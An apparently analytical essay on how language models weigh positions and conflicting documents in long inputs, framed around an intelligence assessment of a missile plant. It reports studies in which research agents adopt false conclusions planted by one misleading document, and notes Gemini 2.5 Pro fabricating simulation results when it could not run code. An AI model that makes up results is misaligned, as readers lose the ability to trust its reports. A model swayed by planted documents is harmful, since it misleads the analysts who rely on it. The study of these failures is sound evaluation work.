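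Chowdhury cautions that influence of this kind does not directly measure retrieval accuracy. The formula also omits query-key matching, which has no effect on average in a random network but which a trained network uses to pick out relevant text. A token with little influence on a typical input can therefore have a large influence on an input where it matches the question.

In an earlier theory, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in attention without residual connections, influence becomes concentrated on the first token as layers are added. Their proof relies on the formula for attention weights never producing an exact zero, so every layer passes on at least a little of the earliest text. It does not require the weights to be equal.

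Wu and colleagues also examined positional encodings, which give a model information about each token's position. One kind lowers the match between two tokens by a fixed amount *m* for each token of distance. Under simplifying assumptions, influence then peaks at a distance of about *t*/(*e<sup>m</sup>* − 1) from the final token, where *t* is the number of layers. The encoding favours recent text within each layer, but adding layers moves the peak towards earlier text. If *m* is 0.01, the peak is about 2,400 tokens back with 24 layers and twice as far back with 48.

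They then trained small networks to look up a label among eight pairs of items and labels. When the right pair was equally likely to appear in any position in the training examples, deeper networks did better on early pairs. A U-shaped curve appeared only when the right pair was always first or last in the training examples, and only in networks with positional encodings. This suggests that training data is a cause. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that dense retrievers did best when evidence appeared in the same position as in their training data.

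Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tried to predict how influence varies with position in already trained models. They measured how much each layer of ten models relied on attention and how much on the residual connection, and used those measurements in the calculation. They scored each prediction by how far influence would have to move, as a fraction of the input's length, to turn the predicted curve into the measured one. Over 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance was 0.62 with attention alone and 0.09 with the measured mix. Most of these tests used inputs of 256 tokens, about a quarter of one 800-word report. The paper leaves the link from influence to accuracy for future work.

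All three theories imply that the causal mask favours the start of the input, but they differ on why the end is also favoured. Chowdhury attributes this to residual connections and reports that removing the positional encoding from an untrained model changes almost nothing. Herasimchyk and colleagues find that residual connections and positional encodings both contribute, and in the experiments of Wu and colleagues the training data mattered too. These findings can be reconciled, since a positional encoding that acts on queries and keys can have little effect while the queries and keys are random, as they are in an untrained model.

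If training data can shape the curve, developers should be able to remove much of it through training, at least for the tasks they train on. Finding out how far they have succeeded requires testing the accuracy of current models, because it cannot be determined from any of the three theories.

### Finding one passage in a million tokens

In the simplest test of whether position matters, a researcher hides a fact in a long text and asks the model for it. For *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, McKinnon (2025) inserted 20 invented exchanges at even intervals throughout the script of the television series *Friends* and asked 26 questions about them. In one exchange, Monica names honey lavender as her favourite ice cream. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all 26 questions correctly at each of seven text lengths, the longest of which filled 92 percent of its context window, so accuracy did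 not drop for facts in the middle. However, the questions closely followed the wording of the inserted lines, and no line contradicted another.

OpenAI's MRCR v2 is harder because the hidden items resemble one another. The input is a long conversation in which a user makes many requests and repeats one of them several times, such as a request for a poem on a particular subject. The model must reproduce a specific reply, such as the sixth of eight poems. It is scored from 0 to 100 percent on how closely its text matches the original, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit.

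OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for the version with eight identical requests. Each figure is the model's best result across its settings for how long to reason.

| Length of input | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

The longer range starts at about 470 reports of 800 words. OpenAI does not break the scores down by position, but the averages limit how much lower the scores in the middle could be. If the target replies were spread evenly over the input and every lost point came from the middle third, GPT-6 Astra would still have scored about 89 percent there, and GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored 21 percent. Sol's average is therefore consistent with a severe lost-in-the-middle effect, though it doesn't show that there was one.

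Position now makes almost no difference to this kind of task in at least one current model. But the task is narrow, because the prompt specifies exactly which passage to find and the model can recognise that passage by its form. An officer who asks whether the missile plant is reopening does not tell the model to look for the electricity contract. To use the contract, the model has to notice that its lapse bears on the question, and then combine it with the rest of the file.

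### Combining many parts of the input

GraphWalks tests whether a model can combine information from different parts of its input. The input is a long list of links between points in a network. In one version of the task, the model must find the points reached by following links outward from a given start for a set number of steps. The links it needs are scattered throughout the list, and the model can tell that each one is relevant only after finding the one before it. Answers receive an F1 score, which falls if they omit correct points or include wrong ones.

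According to the website Agentpedia, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 and its Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 on a test of following chains of links through inputs of 256,000 tokens. At one million tokens, their scores fell to 79.4 and 68.1. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at that length on a simpler version, which asks only for the points that link directly to a given point. As of mid-2026, collecting every direct mention of something in a file that long was close to solved, but following a chain through it was not.

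It's hard to tell how newer models do, because developers have changed their tests. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports only MRCR v2 under long context. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 replaced GraphWalks with ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a computer program from a compiled copy and its documentation. Opus 5 passed 83 percent of the hidden tests after one session and 93 percent after five. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also has ProgramBench as its only long-context test. ProgramBench is demanding, with inputs of up to a million tokens, and a good score suggests that the model can keep track of a great deal. But the score doesn't show whether the model neglected a particular page of the documentation, because a model can often rebuild a function correctly without that page.

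A long input might lower a model's scores because of its length or because it contains more text that can mislead the model. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) separated these two explanations by shortening some inputs from the middle, regardless of content, and others by cutting only text irrelevant to the answer. The tests included GraphWalks, with inputs of up to 200,000 tokens, and BABILong, which scatters short facts about people moving between rooms through the text of old books.

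The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for the full input and for a quarter of it.

| Test and model | Full input | Quarter left, irrelevant text cut | Quarter left, middle cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| BABILong, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| BABILong, GPT-5.5 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| GraphWalks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| GraphWalks, GPT-5.5 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

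Removing irrelevant text helped Sonnet 4.6 on BABILong but made no significant difference to Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 on either BABILong or GraphWalks. So filler did little to hurt the larger models, and the chain of steps itself presumably held them back on GraphWalks. The output limit may also have contributed. Arjmandi allowed the Claude models only 256 tokens to answer each BABILong question and GPT-5.5 up to 2,048, so the gap between them on that test is weak evidence of how well each reads.

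Cutting the middle of the input severely lowered the scores of every model in the table. With a quarter of the input left, fewer than 1 percent of the BABILong samples still had all their facts. A model may use the middle of its input less well than the ends, but it still uses it. Some developers have nonetheless concluded from the lost-in-the-middle effect that the middle is the safest part to drop when a file is too long. Arjmandi calls this a non sequitur, and the scores support that criticism. If software trims the middle of a file on the missile plant, the model can't use the reports there at all, when it might otherwise have used them only somewhat less well than the rest.

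### Evidence that shares few words with the question

Distance from the question also matters more for some documents than for others. Most current models encode position with RoPE, which splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at a different speed, by an angle that depends on the token's position. Zhang, Ping and colleagues (2026) explain in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* that a pair that has gone through a full turn no longer gives a reliable signal of distance, much as a minute hand alone doesn't show which hour it is.

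In a typical configuration with 64 pairs, about 53 still give a consistent signal between tokens 100 places apart, about 30 do so at 32,000 places, and the same formula gives about 16 at one million. The model therefore has fewer pairs with which to match the question to distant text. A distant document that repeats the question's words may still match strongly enough, but one that bears on the question only indirectly can lose fewer pairs before the match becomes too weak.

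The NoLiMa test isolates this case by using evidence that shares few words with the question. Zhang and colleagues ran it on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Averaged over inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the models' accuracy ranged from 11.5 to 28.5 percent. On a more literal test that hides one key among many similar ones, the same models scored between 66 and 99.6 percent, even though that average included inputs twice as long. These models are far smaller than GPT-6 Astra, and the gap may be much narrower in large models. But a developer who reports only literal retrieval scores has not shown how well a model finds evidence like the electricity contract.

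Zhang and colleagues also propose a partial fix that needs no training. The model processes the input once, and software records which sentences a few selected attention heads (parallel units within a layer) match most strongly to the question. On a second pass, the software compresses the positions of the other sentences, which brings the selected ones closer to the question. Accuracy on NoLiMa rose from 28.5 to 46.1 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 11.5 to 24.1 percent in Ministral-8B.

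The method requires access to a model's internals, so it suits an agency that runs an open model on its own machines. It also makes word order less clear in any text that the attention heads rank low. If they rank the electricity contract low, the method could worsen the model's neglect of it. The gains on NoLiMa suggest that the heads often rank indirect evidence high, though clearly not always.

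### Position in real search results

Most experiments on position place one useful passage among useless passages that do little harm. Real search results are messier. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested whether position still matters in such results. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from search results. They used factual questions from three standard collections and four open models, three from the Llama 3 family and one from Qwen 2.5.

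They first measured how misleading a passage is. They gave a model the question and a single passage that lacked the answer, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not help. The distracting effect of passage *p* on question *q* is the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$DE_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

They called a passage a hard distractor if this probability was above 0.8 and a weak one if it was below 0.2. With dense retrievers, more than 60 percent of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten results. Retrievers that found more of the relevant passages also returned more misleading ones.

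With one relevant passage among four weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B showed a shallow version of the familiar U-shaped curve. Its accuracy was 80.8 percent when the relevant passage came first, 79.0 percent when it came second and 82.7 percent when it came last. Hard distractors also had more effect at the ends, misleading the model in 36 to 44 percent of cases when they came first or last and in 28 to 34 percent when they came in between.

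Cuconasu and colleagues then gave the models the actual top five search results in various orders. The table shows the percentage of 1,500 questions the models answered correctly with the strongest search system.

| Order of the five passages | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | 68.5 | 74.3 |
| Highest-ranked last, next to the question | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| Random | 71.0 | 74.6 |
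| Highest-ranked in the places the model uses best | 71.7 | 74.3 |
| Highest-ranked in the places where distractors do least harm | 70.8 | 75.5 |

No order produced significantly different results from a random one. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that this is because relevant passages and hard distractors both tend to rank near the top. Moving the highest-ranked passages into favoured positions therefore increases the influence of both, and the two effects roughly cancel.

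This is good evidence that reordering search results is not worth much effort when the aim is a higher average score on factual questions, but it is weaker evidence about contrary documents. The cancellation depends on helpful and harmful passages having similar ranks. If contrary reports tend to rank lower than supporting ones, as indirect evidence like the electricity contract probably does, a system that lists results in ranked order will keep putting them in the same unfavourable places. The bias would then consistently work against one side of the question. Averaging over many questions would not reveal it, although running one question with its documents in several orders might. The study also had no documents that contradict each other. Order can matter separately for those, because a model may favour whichever account comes first or last.

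Even so, the bias is probably small for short lists. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the best and worst positions differed by less than four percentage points. A document that misses the search cutoff, as the electricity contract did, has no influence at all. Cuconasu and colleagues advise against giving the model more than about ten passages, because by then a good retriever has usually found the answer to a factual question and further passages mostly add noise. But an assessment of the missile plant doesn't rest on a single passage, and Arjmandi's results suggest that irrelevant text does little harm to larger models' performance. For a question like that, giving the model 40 reports would probably increase the influence of contrary evidence more than finding the best order for 20.

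## How models weigh documents that disagree

Suppose the search has returned the electricity contract and every other report on the missile plant, and the model can repeat the contents of each. It must still determine how much the contract should change its estimate of the probability that the plant is reopening. Directive 203 provides no way to measure this, but probability theory does, in principle.

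### What a document ought to count for

Let *R* stand for the plant reopening, *N* for its staying shut and *D* for a document. Bayes' rule gives the odds after reading the document:

$$\frac{P(R\mid D)}{P(N\mid D)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(D\mid R)}{P(D\mid N)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before reading the document. The last is the likelihood ratio, which compares the document's probability if the plant were reopening with its probability if the plant were not.

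Suppose the plant is initially as likely to reopen as to stay shut. A provincial governor then announces that it will reopen, and such an announcement is three times as likely if the plant will reopen than if it won't. The odds of reopening rise to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The plant's electricity contract has also lapsed, which is ten times as likely if the plant is staying shut, so the odds fall to 0.3 to 1, or 23 percent.

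If three newspapers printed the governor's announcement, the file may hold it three times. Once an analyst has seen it in one paper, the other two are about as likely to carry it whether or not the reopening will happen. Their likelihood ratios are close to 1, so the estimate should stay at 23 percent. A model that treated each article as a fresh announcement would triple the odds three times, to 27 to 1, and would still put the chance of reopening at 73 percent after reading the contract, even if it gave the contract the right weight.

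Nobody can look up the likelihood ratio of a document such as a utility's filing, so most experiments test for errors that can be detected without it. For example, a model may count copies of a document as new evidence, or give a different answer when the same documents are presented in a different order.

### GroupQA and its contested questions

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, January 2026) introduced GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 documents that take a side on them. The questions include whether caffeine improves long-term memory and whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Naphade turned each question into a positive and a negative statement, searched Google for both, and had two language models label the side each result took. A manual check of 100 labels found 99 of them correct. The models under test received one paragraph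 from each document, about 380 words on average, with no added details about the document's source or date. A typical question has nine documents, split almost evenly between yes and no.

The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1-8B and a Gemini 2.5 model. Each gave its prior probability of "yes" and then another after seeing the documents. Naphade's measure of plasticity is the average size of the change over *n* questions:

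$$PL=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|P(\text{Yes}\mid q_i,D_i)-P(\text{Yes}\mid q_i)\bigr|$$

The reported plasticity is 0.0074 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, which would make the larger model ten times as rigid. That probably overstates the gap. Llama's average probability of "yes" rose from 0.681 before the documents to 0.688 after, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.551 to 0.629, so the plasticity figures appear to be differences between averages, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. If documents move one question from 0.9 to 0.6 and another from 0.3 to 0.6, the average stays at 0.6, but each probability has changed by 0.3, so plasticity is 0.3.

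A second analysis, of ten Llama and Qwen models on 100 questions, is a better guide. Naphade fitted the curve 0.180*x*<sup>−0.097</sup>, where *x* is the number of parameters in billions. It gives a plasticity of 0.18 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion. Larger models were still more rigid, but plasticity fell by only a third over that range, and size accounted for slightly less than half of the variation. Rigidity may also be appropriate, for example when nine documents split five to four and the model already has good knowledge of the subject.

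It is more worrying if the prior is itself one-sided. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked 32 models 1,094 questions on which reputable sources give different answers, with no documents to consult. The best model gave all the verified answers 52.4 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 45 percent of the time and gave only some of them in another 52 percent. Models tended to recall the account that appeared in more documents, so a version of events that dominated old reporting starts with an advantage over a newer one. (The same prior may already have tilted the search.)

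With all of GroupQA's documents in the context window, the models changed their answers on 10 to 22 percent of questions. Their answers agreed with the majority of the documents 68 to 73 percent of the time. Random guessing would agree about half the time, and a model trained on the same web that supplied the documents might often agree with the majority without reading them. The agreement rate is therefore only weak evidence that the models were counting how many documents supported each answer.

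The order of the documents had a small effect. Naphade gave the models one document on each side and swapped their order. All four models were more likely to keep their prior answer when the document that agreed with it came first, and for Llama the difference was 3.5 percent. This isn't the lost-in-the-middle effect, which requires more than two documents.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports a larger order effect in simulated trials, where conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Order effects remained when the models were prompted to follow Bayes' rule, under which order can't matter because the likelihood ratios have the same product in any order. If the result carries over to documents, a model that reads the electricity contract and then a vague second-hand remark that the plant seems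 quiet could be less convinced that the plant is shut than if it had read only the contract.

### Repetition and paraphrase

Naphade also gave the models up to ten documents, all of which opposed the models' prior answer. The documents were separate in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other.

| Model | Answers flipped by separate documents | Answers flipped by paraphrases | Average number needed, separate | Average number needed, paraphrases |
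|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers than separate documents did, but needed more documents on average to do so. This can happen because Naphade averaged the number needed only over questions where the answer flipped, so extra late flips raise both the number of flips and the average. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, separate documents flip 50 answers at the first document, 10 at the second and 5 at the fourth, which makes 65 flips and an average of 1.4 documents. If paraphrases flip 40 at the first, 15 at the second and 20 at the fourth, that makes 75 flips and an average of 2.0. Llama's results roughly followed this pattern, with separate documents flipping more answers when the window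 held one or two documents and paraphrases overtaking them as more arrived.

Some of that late advantage may arise because many questions ran out of separate documents first. The average question has fewer than five on each side, whereas a model can write any number of paraphrases. Even so, a paraphrase adds almost no evidence beyond the first document, so ten paraphrases should hardly ever flip an answer that one did not.

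Answers flipped less often when Naphade started with one document on each side than when the context window held no contrary document. With this balanced start, separate documents had more effect than paraphrases in Llama, but paraphrases still had more effect in some of the smaller models.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested the effect of exact copies in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They showed four models news reports containing false claims about invented people, so the models had no other information about them, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

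| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| Phi-4 14B | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note did not change this. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise in acceptance from 64 to 76 percent with copies was not statistically significant, but it accepted the claim every time when given three different wordings. The note should have returned its acceptance to about 64 percent, because three copies of one report are no more evidence than one. Instead, acceptance fell to zero, even for true claims. The model seems to have treated the note as a warning against the story, so an agency that labels its reprints could end up suppressing accurate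 reports.

Copies are common in open sources. Metales and colleagues matched 18.9 percent of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. Their software, which compares wording, detected 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models. Removing duplicates by wording would therefore remove the extra copies of the governor's announcement if three newspapers had printed it verbatim, but it would miss three agencies' separate summaries of the same agent's report.

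Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tried to separate repeated text from a larger number of sources. They gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about a fictional person, place or thing and attributed each fact to a made-up source. Most models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. When two social media accounts each supplied a table contradicting a government table, every model switched to the accounts' version. Showing one account's table twice had almost the same effect, shifting preferences by 30 points compared with 34. But when a single table carried both accounts' names, the shift was only 6 points. What counted was seeing the text again, and an extra source added little. (Llama 3.2 3B behaved differently in the news test, where it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet.)

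Telling the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" weakened the effect of repetition but did not remove it. Extra training reduced the effect by nearly 80 percent in one small model.

How models rank sources is a separate problem for intelligence work. Preferring government sources to individuals is reasonable when looking up a company's registered address, but in the missile plant case it would mean ranking a foreign ministry's denial above the account of an agent who works there.

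An agency cannot escape these errors by running several agents and taking a vote if they all read the same file. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

### Evidence against a conclusion already drawn

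GroupQA measures how far documents move a model from what it learned in training. An agent halfway through an assessment has usually also written down its own conclusion, which the next report may contradict.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested this with invented words, so that knowledge from training could not help. A problem in their style might state that atools usually glow and that Kitylu is an atool, so it is reasonable to conclude that Kitylu glows. An update then states that Kitylu is an exception. After each update, the model answers whether the conclusion holds and, in one of the two kinds of problem, whether the update strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. The correct answers follow from the stated rules.

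The bias gap is a model's accuracy on updates that support a conclusion it has just endorsed, minus its accuracy on updates that defeat one. Sadhu and colleagues found a statistically significant gap in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type. On problems about general rules and their exceptions, GPT-5.1 had a gap of 0.94 and withdrew its conclusion after only 3.5 percent of the updates that defeated it. The gap was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 70B and less than 0.1 for three of the four Gemma 4 models. On problems about properties that a category passes down to its members, most gaps were smaller, and GPT-5.1's was 0.25.

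The models often correctly identified the direction of the evidence they failed to act on. GPT-5-mini labelled 95 percent of the defeating updates as weakening the conclusion, but changed its answer after only 20 percent of them. An analyst who asked this model whether the electricity contract counts against reopening would get the right answer, but the model's next estimate might not change.

Sadhu and colleagues' term "confirmation bias" may be too specific. A model that answered "yes" every time would have a bias gap of 1, because repeating "yes" is correct after every supporting update and wrong after every defeating one. The gap therefore combines resistance to contrary evidence with a tendency to repeat the last answer. These have the same practical result if the contrary report arrives second, but if it arrives first, a model that merely repeats itself would keep the contrary view.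 The updates in this test were also conclusive, whereas an electricity contract only shifts the odds.

Other work is split on whether models under-react. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B changed its estimates by about the right amount early in a repeated game and by too little later. But in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models choosing which experiments to run reacted too strongly to new data, and the first results overwrote most of their prior. The paper rules out entrenchment in those tasks. The findings may differ because experimental results arrive as measurements to fit, while a defeating update requires the model to reverse a sentence it has just written. This is a guess, since no study has compared the two conditions with the same evidence.

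### Why reasoning helped in one test and hardly mattered in another

Many current models can write out long reasoning before they answer. In Sadhu and colleagues' tests, turning this on cut Qwen3-32B's bias gap from 0.67 to 0.01 on rules and exceptions, and from 0.30 to 0.07 on inherited properties. But in GroupQA, asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point, and Naphade concluded that the reasoning mostly justified an answer the model had already reached.

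The procedure explains part of the difference. Naphade's prompt asked the model to reason after giving its first answer, so it already had an answer in its context to justify, whereas Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering. The GroupQA figure is also an average in which rises and falls can cancel out, though a plot of individual answers shows that most of them barely moved either.

The rest probably comes from the problems themselves. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify invented proteins from experimental results. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and the likelihood of each result for each protein, which is everything Bayes' rule needs. Without reasoning, models gave the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact calculator that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, three recent open models came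 close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. On a harder version that needed simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run code and matched the exact method when it could.

Reasoning works well for applying a rule to known quantities. A puzzle about atools provides the rule, and the protein task provides the likelihoods. A question about caffeine and memory provides neither, so a model that reasons at length about nine web pages still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

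That suggests asking the model to estimate, document by document, how likely each would be if the plant were reopening and if it were not, and then to combine the numbers. Filbry and colleagues tried something similar with the game of 20 Questions, using likelihoods that the models estimated themselves. Reasoning made all three models more consistent with their own estimates, and the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. The estimates could still be wrong, but a human analyst could at least see that the model had treated a lapsed power contract as equally likely whether or not the plant was reopening, and object.

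Reasoning doesn't reliably remove the bias, even on logic puzzles. GPT-5-mini, which reasons by default, still had a bias gap of 0.67 on rules and exceptions, although its gap was close to zero on inherited properties.

### When a single document wins

A lone contrary document can often change a model's answer, despite the findings on rigidity. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on professional-level questions in health, psychology and economics. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time unaided, then added a document arguing for a wrong answer. Across all five models combined, most responses followed the document, though the GPT and Claude models did so less often than the others. Only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict.

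In GroupQA, models changed few answers when the window held documents on both sides. When every document opposed the model's prior, even separate documents flipped about two-thirds of answers, usually after one or two. A model's prior does little to stop it accepting a document that nothing else in the window contradicts. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that when two sources disagree, the model tends to pick one without mentioning the other.

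In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web repeatedly and write long reports. They ran two open agent systems, each with three language models, on 100 research tasks. No report endorsed the false conclusion under test without a misleading document, but 54.7 percent did when one appeared among the search results. The figure was 61 percent with three such documents and 58.3 percent with five. The misleading documents' rank in the results made almost no difference.

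Presentation and timing mattered more. Reports adopted the false conclusion 61 percent of the time when the document looked like a research paper and 37.5 percent when it looked like a social media post. The rate was about 15 points higher for documents from high-authority institutions than for those from low-authority ones. It was 40.5 percent when the document arrived before the research began and 85.5 percent when the document arrived just before the final write-up, perhaps because nothing the agent read afterwards could displace it.

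The rate of zero without the document is less striking than it sounds, because many of the false conclusions were too specific for any ordinary source to suggest. Some also concerned things that do not exist, and few real documents would contradict such claims. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents treat unopposed documents than of how they weigh evidence on two sides. It does show that the agents failed to use an ability they had, since five search-equipped models, including all three that powered the agents, had classified every document as misleading when their only task was to check it.

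*DRNOISE* (2026) adds documents that contradict the correct answer to the archive. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single document gives the answer, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate dates and shipping records. A second set of records leads to the same supplier. The test then adds one document that directly names a different supplier.

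| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

Nearly all the damage came from agents switching to the wrong answer given in the added document. GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one truthful record in every run, but with the false document present it searched an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1. The share of runs in which it retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16 percent.

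A simple model in the same paper explains why evidence in pieces loses. Suppose that refuting the false statement takes *m* more searches, and that before each one the agent has a probability *s* of deciding it has seen enough. Even if every search succeeds and the agent uses a refutation perfectly once it has one, it gives the false answer with probability

$$1-(1-s)^m$$

If *s* is 0.2, the agent is wrong 20 percent of the time when the refutation is one search away and 67 percent of the time when it is five searches away. In this model, the agent errs because believing the direct statement takes no further work, not because it gives any document the wrong weight.

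The experiments largely support this account. In a single set of GPT-5.4 runs with the false document present, 12 of 100 answers were correct. Replacing one set of records with a document that stated the true answer raised that to 63. With all the original records placed directly in the context window alongside the false document, 91 were correct. Most of the failures therefore came from stopping early, and giving the model the whole file avoids most of them. The nine answers that were still wrong, and two cases in which an agent retrieved a clear refutation and ignored it, were errors in weighing the documents. Intelligence files would presumably produce more such errors, since their records seldom prove a single answer.

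A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score only from 12 to 28. Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 64–67, though whoever wrote them knew what the trap was. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a verification prompt cut one system's rate of false conclusions from 60–76 percent to 37–57 percent, depending on the language model.

### Which documents gain and which lose

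The best-supported finding is that models give more weight to one document that states the conclusion outright than to several that only imply it, and this holds for some of the newest models tested. Models also give more weight to claims that are repeated, especially in varied wording, to documents that look official or scholarly, and to documents that agree with an answer the model has already given. Documents that come first or last can also get more weight. This effect ranges from slight in GroupQA to large when a document reaches an agent just before it writes. A likelihood ratio might justify some extra weight for an authoritative source, but it would justify none for a paraphrase.

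The electricity contract has almost none of these advantages. It appears once, in a utility's filing, and bears on the question only indirectly. If the same file contains several versions of the governor's announcement, the model will probably give the contract too little weight. The official's denial from the search example is also a contrary document, but it is short, direct and from the government, so a model could easily give it too much weight. If the government had denied the reopening in every newspaper while the evidence for it was in imagery and procurement records, the same habits would have pushed the estimate towards the plant staying shut. Whether the errors amount to selective neglect therefore depends on which side the plain statements support.

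It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the models of late 2026. GroupQA's largest model dates from 2024, and the clearest results on exact copies come from two small models. Luo and colleagues and *DRNOISE* used models from 2026, but none of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or anything as recent. Given the gains from reasoning, newer models probably combine stated probabilities well and withdraw a conclusion when a rule requires it, but judging how much weight an ambiguous report deserves is a different skill. The only sign of progress on copies was that identical ones did not sway Gemini 2.5 Pro, but reworded copies still did.

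## What is lost between reading and the finished report

Forty reports on the missile plant come to about 32,000 words. An agent that turns them into a 1,600-word assessment has to cut 95% of the text. When several agents share the work, most of the cutting happens before any of them starts writing the assessment, because each agent passes on a shorter text than it received and the next usually works from that.

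### A fuel report on its way to the key judgments

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source deep-research systems, which write cited reports from web searches. In all three, a searcher condenses the pages a search engine returns, a researcher turns the searcher's output into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Nvidia's AI-Q also has a planner, which writes an outline. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator writes the plan before the system searches for anything, and a separate reporter drafts one chapter at a time.

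Suppose a system like this is analyzing reports on the missile plant. A clerk at a fuel depot, who has seen the delivery log, reports that deliveries to the plant stopped on 3 March and that the depot has sent its two tanker drivers elsewhere. A second source reports that trucks carrying cement are still arriving.

| Agent | Text it receives | Text it passes on | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
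| Planner | The question of whether the plant is reopening | An outline with headings for construction, staff, official statements and logistics | Nothing yet, but no heading asks for signs that the plant is staying shut |
| Searcher | The clerk's report, 800 words | "A depot clerk reports that fuel deliveries stopped on 3 March" | The reassigned drivers and the clerk's access to the log |
| Researcher | That sentence and another about cement trucks | "Logistics reporting is mixed" | What stopped, when, and who reported it |
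| Orchestrator | Notes under all four headings | "The plant will probably reopen by summer, given new construction, recruitment and official statements" | Any sign that the evidence on logistics was divided |

Nothing in the third column misreports the evidence. The researcher's summary does the most damage, because it correctly says that one report points each way but gives a halted fuel supply the same weight as some loads of cement. Working only from that text, the orchestrator sensibly leaves the point out of a short list of key judgments, because mixed evidence gives no reason to raise or lower the estimate. A more capable orchestrator would probably do the same unless it went back to the clerk's report, which it can do only if the notes include a citation or document number.

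### Errors by stage

To find where errors enter, Hirsch and colleagues ran the three systems on 20 research tasks and sampled up to 200 pieces of output per agent. For each sentence that needed a citation, a language model checked whether the agent's own inputs supported it and whether the agent had kept the right citations with the content. An agent was therefore not marked down for mistakes already in its inputs. The model's labels matched human annotators' labels for 76 percent of 50 test sentences.

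The table gives the percentage of sampled output with an error.

| Role | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts copied from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
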